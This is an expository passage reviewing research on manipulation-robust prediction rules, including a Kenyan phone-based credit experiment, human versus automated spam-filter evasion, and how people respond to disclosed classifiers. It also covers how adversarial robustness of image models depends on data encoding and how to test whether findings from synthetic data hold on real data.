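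Retraining here means announcing a rule, watching people respond, and fitting a new rule to all the data so far. Björkegren and colleagues stress that this takes over a thousand rounds to approach the robust solution, though the loss has fallen to 4.4 after three rounds and is within 9% of the robust rule's after 100. The damage done by the first two rules is a worse problem than the slow convergence. If the learner uses only the latest round of data, the loss never settles, and even after 1,000 rounds it jumps between about 600 and 11,600.

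The robust rule's loss of 1.94 also depends on who finds manipulation easy. In this set-up, they are exactly the people whose first behaviour is naturally high, and most of them should be paid more. By the response formula, the robust rule pays them about 3.7 more than others with the same natural behaviour, so manipulation helps the policymaker identify them. In the current version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), gaming ability is random. Least squares then has a loss of 4,198 and the robust rule has a loss of 6.86, much closer to the loss of 10 from ignoring behaviour.

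When ability is independent of everything else and β₀ is set correctly, the expected loss has three parts:

$$(b-\beta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(b-\beta)+\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(g)\,\big(\beta^{\top}C^{-1}\beta\big)^2$$

Here b holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance of natural behaviour, and σ² is the part of y that behaviour can't predict. The first term grows as the rule ignores more of the evidence, and the last term grows as the rule puts more weight on behaviour that people can change. In the 2025 example, g is 1 for half of the people and 10 for the rest. Under least squares, manipulation raises their scores by about 9 and 90 respectively, although the correct scores have a standard deviation of only about 3. The robust rule cuts these increases to about 0.2 and 2 by ignoring most of the evidence in the first behaviour.

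With an extra term for a wrong β₀, the same expression gives the loss when the learner overestimates or underestimates manipulation costs. The loss is about 6.6 with correct costs, 9.8 if the learner thinks manipulation costs twice as much as it does, and 7.4 if the learner thinks it costs half as much. In this example, preparing for too much manipulation therefore raises the loss less than preparing for too little. Björkegren and colleagues tested only overestimated costs in 2020.

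### Measuring costs in Kenya

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders score loan applicants on how they use their phones. Participants in Nairobi installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity, but not their content. In control weeks, they received a flat payment. In other weeks, the app offered a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

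These single rewards made it possible to measure manipulation costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) drew the reward at random from six multiples of a base amount, two of them negative, according to the latest online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They also held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants at the start, which gave participants a better chance of manipulating well than they would have had alone.

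People sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent they were paid per text. They called only about 0.5 more people during working hours for each extra cent per person called. The estimated cost parameter is 0.035 for an outgoing text, 0.59 for an outgoing call and 2.24 for a call with someone outside the contact list. The 2026 estimate for the share of time spent near the research office is 184 billion, which means only that payments had practically no effect on that share.

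The data were too noisy to estimate how rewarding one behaviour affects another, so Björkegren and colleagues set those effects to zero. They estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds manipulation 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th, compared with the factor of ten used in the simulations.

A lender that can't run such an experiment might survey people instead. In 2020, 177 respondents, including researchers and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The costs implied by their answers were generally too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. In the 2026 appendix, the survey-based costs for seven behaviours range only from 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs range from 0.035 to 3.5. Even so, the model predicts that a disclosed income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for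 one based on measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. No participant faced the survey-based rule, so this comparison depends on the cost model being right.

### What happened when people saw the rules

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner, an intelligent person or a very active phone user. Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a form of least squares that drops weak predictors, and kept three behaviours. People who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed what they would earn by behaving differently.

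The table gives the observed errors in 2020, as the root of the mean squared error in dollars. The average payment was about $3.

| Target | Standard, secret | Robust, secret | Standard, disclosed | Robust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.24 | 3.23 | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Intelligence | 5.15 | 5.17 | 5.32 | 5.14 |
| Phone activity | 3.66 | 2.97 | 5.76 | 4.01 |
| All three | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

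Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's by 13%. Björkegren and colleagues report 8% for the robust rule because they compare its error when disclosed (4.31) with the standard rule's error when secret (4.00). That is the relevant comparison for a lender that uses a secret standard rule and has to publish a rule.

The same results table includes the cost model's predictions from baseline behaviour, which were errors of $4.34 and $3.85 for the two disclosed rules. Both observed errors were about half a dollar higher. The model predicted the gap between the rules more accurately, at $0.49 compared with the observed $0.62.

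Disclosure accounts for about $0.43 of that $0.62 gap. The robust rule's error was already $0.20 lower among people who didn't see the rule and so could not tell which one they faced. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the robust rule's smaller weights may be the reason.

The 2020 data do not firmly establish even this difference. Disclosure increased the error by $0.93 for the standard rule and $0.50 for the robust one, each with a standard error of about $0.72. The disclosed results come from only 468 person-weeks, although the study had 1,557 participants. For income, the standard rule's error was $3.55 in the control weeks and $3.24 in the secret weeks. Disclosure can't explain that $0.31 difference, which is larger than the robust rule's $0.21 advantage for income.

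In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues report much more precise estimates of the loss from disclosure: 23% for standard rules (standard error 5.9 points) and 9.3% for robust rules (standard error 4.2 points). The estimates themselves have barely changed, so the greater precision probably comes from a different statistical analysis and not from new data. If the new standard errors are right, the experiment is good evidence that robust rules lose less.

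Phone activity contributes about four fifths of the advantage under disclosure when the three targets are weighted equally. Unlike the other two targets, income and intelligence, it is a summary of the phone behaviour itself. Three behaviours explain 62% of the variation in activity, but only 2% in income and less than 1% in intelligence, so the rules for income and intelligence have little accuracy to lose to manipulation.

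The incentives differed in the same way. Under the standard income rule, ten extra calls earned about 6 cents. The response formula predicts that a person of average ability would make one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week, gaining about 5 cents. Under the standard activity rule, the same person would arrange for 30 more incoming texts and gain about 42 cents. The robust activity rule reduces that gain to about 7 cents. The robust rule helped most where manipulation paid best, as the theory predicts, and this makes the pooled result more believable than the standard errors of 2020 alone would.

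The simulation greatly exaggerated the benefit of the robust rule. In root mean squared error, the measure used in the Kenya table, the 2020 simulation has errors of 63 for least squares and 1.4 for the robust rule, a factor of 45. In Kenya the factor was 1.14. The simulated manipulators could raise their scores by many times the normal spread of payments, whereas most Kenyan participants could gain only cents, and no payment could exceed 1,000 shillings. The robust rule had lower error in both settings, but the size of its advantage in the simulation depended on invented manipulation costs.

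The participants were also ordinary phone users who had agreed to take part in a study. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who studied a lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Participants had a week, a calculator and a few cents at stake, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a robust rule would fare against such a person.

### People and an automated attack on the same kind of filter

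There is a rough comparison between human and computed manipulation for spam. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) strengthened filters by repeatedly attacking and retraining them, as Tong and colleagues later did with PDF detectors. The process ends when the attack produces nothing new, usually after 5 to 20 rounds.

The attack can be any procedure that alters a message, including a model of how people alter messages. Li and colleagues took such a model from an earlier experiment by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a support vector machine. They trained one filter normally and another against this model, then measured how much of the spam each caught when tested on the altered emails people had submitted.

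People were much less effective at evading the ordinary filter than the automated attack had been in other tests. Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overstate the risk of evasion in many settings. Retraining against the human model also made the filter clearly better at catching what people had written. But the model came from the same experiment, so this doesn't show that it would predict how a new group of people would behave.

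The gap between the participants and the program has several possible causes. The program used the filter's own scores to choose its changes, and it altered word frequencies without having to produce a readable email. The participants had to write one, so some of the gap may reflect the limits of readable text rather than a lack of skill. The sample also had only ten emails, and the participants had far less experience than professional spammers. The test supports only the conclusion that a filter's score under a computed attack can greatly underestimate its performance against amateurs.

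### Whether people make the best response

The robust rule for Kenya and the computed spam attack both assume that the attacker finds the most profitable change. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people can find that change when told exactly how a classifier works. They recruited 100 people in the United States and asked them to advise a relative applying to college. A bar chart showed participants how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application.

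Participants had ten hours to divide between two or four parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1. The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

| Condition | Best answer | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | At most 6 hours on either | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts, similar weights | At most 4 hours on any | 14 of 25 |
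| Two parts, unequal weights | 8 hours and 2 hours | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 8 hours on the interview, none on the LinkedIn profile | 1 of 24 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part. They fell short by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-part condition, 18 of the 24 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour was wasted.

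Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this with a function that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed for the way people misjudge probabilities. With two parts, a person perceives the first weight θ as

$$p(\theta)=\exp\!\big(-(-\ln\theta)^{a}\big)$$

and gives the rest to the other part. If a is 1, the perception is correct, and lower values mean more distortion. Suppose the résumé has a weight of 0.78, an invented value that fits the best answer in the table. With a at 0.64, a person perceives it as about 0.66. The best answer changes when the perceived weight falls below two thirds, because a fifth hour on the résumé (2.5 points) then seems to be worth less than a first hour on the cover letter (5 points). This person spends 6 hours on the résumé and 4 on the letter, two hours away from the best answer.

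From this kind of reasoning, Ebrahimi and colleagues infer that a is at most 0.64 with two unequal parts and at most 0.55 with four. These limits hold if the Prelec function is right, but the experiment doesn't test it against other explanations. Much of the data also fits a simpler explanation, that people ignore the chart and divide the hours evenly. Doing so gives a correct answer in both conditions with similar weights and a wrong one in both conditions with unequal weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention that people may dislike leaving any part untouched.

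The participants also had little reason to search for the best answer, because they earned $16 an hour whatever they answered, for a task of about five and a half minutes. With the invented weights, the best answer raises the total score by 25.6 points, the 6-and-4 split by 23.9 and an even split by 22.5. A real applicant might take more care over such a difference, or might ask someone who knows the system. The study is good evidence that a clear explanation of a classifier isn't enough to produce best responses, but weak evidence about how large the errors would be when people have something to lose.

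Poor manipulation doesn't always help the organisation that uses the classifier. If families in the school example misjudge the rule and buy too few books, the school wrongly rejects some children, just as it does when books cost more than it assumed. With only one feature, the school could correct this by lowering its threshold. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that with several features, an organisation may do worse with biased applicants than with rational ones, even if it knows about the bias and adjusts for it. This happens when the bias stops a larger number of qualified applicants than unqualified ones from being accepted.

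The Kenyan method avoids part of this problem because it measures costs from what people did. If participants overlooked an easy way to send texts, the estimated cost of texting is higher, and the robust rule accounts for that. But Björkegren and colleagues measured costs by offering people one reward at a time, while the final test used a rule with three weights. The method assumes that people respond to the combination as they would to each reward separately, but the application task suggests that they find combinations hard. The Kenyan data can't settle whether the assumption holds. For the disclosed standard income rule, the formula predicts one more call and 11 fewer texts a week. Across both kinds of disclosed income rule, people made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, with standard errors of 9 and 15.

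## When synthetic findings hold on real data, and how to check

The robust rule's error was lower than the standard rule's by a factor of 45 in the simulation and 1.14 in Kenya. Whether the synthetic finding held on real data therefore depends on whether the conclusion is about which rule has the lower error or how much lower it is.

### Three claims that may carry over

A synthetic test can support a claim about the direction of an effect, for example, that training for an attack raises accuracy under that attack. It can also support a ranking of methods or a numerical estimate, such as the size of a gain or the best attack strength to assume. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

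Researchers often measure the link between synthetic and real results with a correlation across methods or models, which mostly tests whether the two rank them in the same order. Suppose three defences gain 10, 20 and 30 points on synthetic data and 1, 2 and 3 points on real data. The correlation is perfect, although the real gains are ten times smaller. If the defences instead lose 3, 2 and 1 points on real data, the correlation is still perfect, but all three make the predictor worse.

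To test whether the direction of an effect holds on real data, an experimenter can check whether it has the same sign on both datasets. For a ranking, they can count how many pairs of methods come in the same order. For the size of an effect, they have to compare the sizes directly. For a best parameter value, they can measure how much accuracy they would lose by using the synthetic data's best value on the real data, because two datasets can have different best values even when the choice between them barely affects accuracy. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues at an attack strength of 0.7, using the best C_f for the separated Gaussians on Spambase would lower accuracy by one point, which is within the noise, but using the best one for the overlapping Gaussians would lower it by four.

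### The same images with different pixel values

Robust accuracy is hard to predict from one dataset to another because it depends on how the inputs are encoded as numbers. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that reversibly re-encoding the inputs can't change the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo the encoding first. But the attacker's budget applies to the new numbers, so robust accuracy can change.

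In their example, d features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, the label depends on whether the first feature exceeds one half. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all features exceeds d/2. Both versions have a rule that makes no errors on unaltered inputs. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. In the first version, the attack succeeds only if the first feature is that close to one half, which is true of 6% of inputs whatever the value of d. In the second, the attacker can push all the features in the same direction. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error is then at least

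$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

which is 92% for 3,072 features, the number in a CIFAR-10 image. A normal approximation to the sum gives a robust error of 27% with 10 features, 72% with 100 and almost 100% with 3,072.

They then looked for the same effect in real images. For CIFAR-10, they changed each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

$$\hat{x}^{(p)}=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

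A saturation level p of 2 leaves the images unchanged. At 16, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91, which makes the colours harsh but leaves the objects recognisable. At 1, pixel values move towards the middle of the range. Ding and colleagues trained new networks on each version of the images and tested them on that same version, with an attack budget of 8/255 throughout.

| Saturation level | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, robust accuracy |
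|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| No limit (only 0 and 1) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between levels 1 and 16, robust accuracy rises by 46 points, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks varies by about two points. Ding and colleagues saw the opposite effect on robust accuracy when they blurred the edges of the strokes in handwritten digits, which adds grey pixels. Robust accuracy fell from 98.1% on pure black and white images to 83.1% on the most blurred ones, while clean accuracy under ordinary training stayed near 99%. Even a change in brightness, such as a different camera setting might cause, noticeably altered the robust accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

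A synthetic dataset can therefore be as hard as a real one for an ordinary classifier and still give a very different robust accuracy. Two datasets can also rank in opposite orders on clean and robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary network scored 92.7%, and an adversarially trained one scored 65.3% under attack. Reducing the same pictures to outlines lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 88.3% but raised the robust accuracy to 86.6%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.5 points on the original pictures but only 1.1 on the outlines, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can differ even between two versions of the same images.

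These experiments show how sensitive robust accuracy is, but none tests a finding from fully synthetic data. Ding and colleagues changed one property of real photographs at a time, which makes the cause of a difference much easier to identify than in a comparison of Gaussian points with photographs.

### Rankings

Ding and colleagues also found that the ranking of two networks, one four times as wide as the other, changed with saturation. The narrow network had higher robust accuracy at all seven levels up to 3 (45.5% against 43.2% on the original images), and the wide one did at all seven levels from 4 upwards. The gaps are only one to four points, but chance is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because on the original images the wide network classified 90% of its training examples correctly under attack, compared with 50% for the narrow one. The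 wide network had higher clean accuracy at every level, so comparing clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the reversal.

*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct attempt to rank real models with Gaussian data. It scores pretrained networks without using any real images. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation, and users train a simple classifier on these representations for their own task. *SynBench* draws points from two Gaussian classes at many separations, feeds them into the network as if they were images, and works out the best robust linear rule for the resulting representations.

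For each separation, they measured how far the correctly classified points lie from the boundary, relative to half the distance between the class means. For the Gaussian data themselves, the average is known exactly. If the best rule has accuracy a, and z is the value at which Φ(z) = a, it equals

$$1+\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\;a\,z}$$

At an accuracy of 90%, this distance is 1.15. Ko and colleagues averaged these distances over the separations at which the rule's accuracy exceeded a threshold, and plotted the average against the threshold. The score is the area under this curve for the representations, divided by the area for the original points. A score near 1 means the network preserved almost all of the separation between the classes, and a score near 0 means it lost almost all of it.

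The table compares scores for four image networks with their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of it with noise, blur and similar damage. The scores use thresholds of 70% and above, and ε is the budget the linear rule is built for.

| Network | Score, ε = 0 | Score, ε = 0.8 | CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 (tiny) | 0.01 | 0 | 81.9% | 59.1% |
| ViT-B/16 without extra training | 0.20 | 0.01 | 89.6% | 71.4% |
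| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 95.0% | 81.2% |
| ViT-L/16 (large) | 0.26 | 0.11 | 98.0% | 90.3% |

At an ε of 0, the correlation between the scores and accuracy on CIFAR-10, calculated from these four rows, is 0.92. But the scores put the two best networks in the wrong order, and a user choosing a network would care most about that pair. At an ε of 0.8, all four are in the right order. In both cases, the size of the gap between two scores is a poor guide to the gap in accuracy. With thresholds from 60% upwards, ViT-B/16 scored 0.45 and a version that reads the image in larger patches scored 0.02, but their accuracies on CIFAR-10 differed by less than three points.

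The final version of the work, *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reports a correlation above 0.9 between the scores and average accuracy on real tasks. This is good evidence that Gaussian data can separate weak networks from strong ones. But the correlation doesn't cover robust accuracy, and no attacker caused the damage in the earlier comparison. Ko and colleagues also point out that the ranking on real data varies. ViT-L/16 did better than ViT-B/16 on 23 of 27 tasks in one evaluation but worse in studies of food photographs, X-rays and magnetic resonance images, so no single score could predict all of these results.

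Larger comparisons exist for image changes that were not designed to fool a model. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their performance on ordinary street photographs with 15 artificial corruptions applied, including snow, fog and blur, to their performance on photographs taken in real snow, fog, rain and darkness. Performance was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the kinds of object. Across networks, average performance under the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance on the real photographs.

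| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost, made by overlaying a picture of frost on the image, was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. Artificial snow was the best match, although it doesn't look much like real snow. These results suggest that visual realism is a poor way to judge a simulation.

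Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to photograph real conditions. The brightness test has a correlation of 0.27 with performance at night, so it accounts for only 7% of the variation. Part of the overall correlation also probably reflects general quality, since better networks tend to do better on every kind of image. Comparing only networks with similar performance on clear photographs would show how well the artificial corruptions predict real performance apart from general quality.

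*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods on three synthetic and five real datasets. The test data differed from the training data in ways such as new backgrounds or a broken link between colour and label. Simple random edits to the training images gave the best overall results on both kinds of data. The full ranking of methods did not carry over from synthetic to real data, because models that combine vision and language did well on simple datasets but much worse on complex real ones.

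### Choosing a parameter on synthetic data

SynBench also tests whether synthetic data can help choose a good parameter value for defending against real attacks. Robust linear probing keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only the final linear layer, using images altered within a budget of ε. Ko and colleagues chose the ε that gave the highest SynBench score. For ViT-B/16, this raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on TinyImagenet, another set of small photographs. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

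This evidence is limited because, in the 2022 results, choosing by score from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gave 0.2 for four of the five networks. Average accuracy on the ordinary and damaged images rose by about half a point for three of the four and fell by 0.1 for the other. For these four networks, always using 0.2, without any Gaussian data, would have given the same results. A better test would use networks with clearly different best values and compare the value chosen on synthetic data with a fixed one.

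### Agreement without a guarantee

A model can do well on artificial data and fail on real data, even if performance on the two is highly correlated across existing models. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately built such a model. Their main experiment uses generated images rather than data with a known formula, such as the Gaussian points in SynBench, though they call both "synthetic".

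If an input has the same correct label, or the same probability of each label, in synthetic and real data, then enough synthetic training data also gives a low error on real data, provided the synthetic distribution covers everything that occurs in reality and makes none of it too rare. If some real inputs lie outside the synthetic distribution, the training data do not constrain what a flexible classifier does with them. This is true even when the gap between the two distributions is tiny, because a flexible classifier can change its answer within that gap.

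Odunlami and colleagues first tested this with distributions they knew exactly. When the real points lay on a ring and the artificial points filled a disk containing it, training on either led to similar accuracy. The artificial data gave less consistent results with small samples, presumably because few of the points landed on the ring. In another test, they moved the artificial disk away from the real one. Moving it across the boundary between the classes soon reduced accuracy to chance, because one class disappeared from the training data. Near a shift of 0.225, some training runs still reached the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. Moving the disk along the boundary did much less harm, even when the disks no longer overlapped. The distance between two distributions is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless one also knows the direction of the difference.

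The image experiment used 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. A model wrote a caption for each, and four image generators produced images from the captions. A classifier trained on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with inverted labels misclassified at most 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones. Testing it only on generated images would not have revealed the problem.

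This classifier's training included real photographs with wrong labels, and Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce one like it. They also trained 90 networks of different designs on generated images alone. For each generator, a network's error on generated images predicted its error on real ones fairly well, and the best match explained 92% of the variation. Both experiments measured error on unaltered images, so the match cannot be assumed to hold for robust accuracy.

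Synthetic findings can guarantee performance on real data if both the classifier's score and the true odds of each label change only gradually. Suppose a classifier gives an artificial input a score of 2, and its score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. Every input within a distance of 0.5 then gets the same label. If the original label was correct and the true odds favour it over that whole distance, all these labels are correct. The extra error on real data is at most the share of real inputs that lie outside every such neighbourhood. This bound is useful for thinking about coverage, but nobody knows how quickly the true odds change for photographs.

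### Checking a synthetic finding

Each of these failures calls for a different check. For example, the Gaussian example with 17 features seems to show that if a learner's guess about attack strength is off by a factor of two, a guess that is too high is safer than one that is too low. When the actual strength is 0.5, a guess of 1.0 loses no points and a guess of 0.25 loses 6.

Before using real data, the experimenter should write down which kind of claim is being tested and what result would count against it. The example is a claim about direction, and it fails if doubling ever worsens performance more than halving does, by more than the noise, within a stated range of attack strengths. Writing this down first prevents the experimenter from choosing the criterion after seeing the results. SynBench scores rank either ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/16 first, depending on ε, so anyone who already knew the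 accuracies on CIFAR-10 could pick a setting that agreed with them. Ko and colleagues avoided this by publishing the whole range of settings.

The next check is to vary the generator, changing one property at a time. Changing the distributions catches findings that hold only for one choice of distribution. If the strong feature's mean falls from 1.5 to 0.6, doubling the guessed attack strength loses 4 points and halving it loses only 3, so the claim that guessing too high is safer already fails on synthetic data. A narrower claim may survive, that guessing too high is safer if some feature stays useful under the strongest attack assumed. Skewed distributions, correlated features and features with only two values are also worth trying. Adding a constant to every feature catches results that depend on where zero lies, as those for the restrained version of the adversarial support vector machine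 probably did. Changing the number of features catches effects that are mild with a few features but much larger with as many as an image has, like the attack on a sum in Ding and colleagues' proof.

The experimenter then uses the real dataset to measure the properties that the surviving claim depends on, and sets the generator to match them. For the narrower claim, the most important property is the accuracy left when the learner uses only features that the attacker can't overcome. Class sizes, correlations between features and the clean accuracy of an ordinary model also matter. Matching catches a generator that differs from the real data in a way that decides the result, but it can't rule out other differences. Ding and colleagues rescaled three versions of the handwritten digits so that the average distance between classes was the same. Robust accuracy still differed between them, at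 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for black and white ones.

A stronger check is to change the suspected property in the real data and see whether the effect changes too. Ding and colleagues suspected that saturated images resist attacks because a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. When they let the attack push pixels outside that range, robust accuracy at a saturation level of 16 stayed at 79.4%, which ruled out this explanation.

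After matching, the experimenter repeats the test on real data with the same attack, then with a different one. If the data and the attack changed together, the experimenter could not tell which caused a disagreement. If the finding fails under the same attack, the cause lies in the data. If it fails only under the new attack, it was specific to the old one, as with the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on a single attack program. Attacks with the same ε can differ in strength between the two datasets, because the features may be on different scales. It is better to compare full attack-strength curves, or to choose the strengths at which an ordinary model loses the same amount of accuracy. Dated records of real attackers, where they exist, allow a further test with an attack that the experimenter did not design.

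Durgule's results on Fashion-MNIST support the direction of the effect in the factor-of-two claim, but not its size, since guessing half lost 60 points there instead of 6.

Finally, the experimenter should report every disagreement with the dataset, the attack and the size of the difference. This catches failures that an average would hide, such as the correlation of 0.27 for night scenes when the overall correlation is 0.76. A disagreement can also suggest what to vary next. For example, a Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, while the Gaussian example has 17 features. Halving causes a 6-point drop with 16 weak features and a 27-point drop with 783, so the number of features could account for part of the gap.
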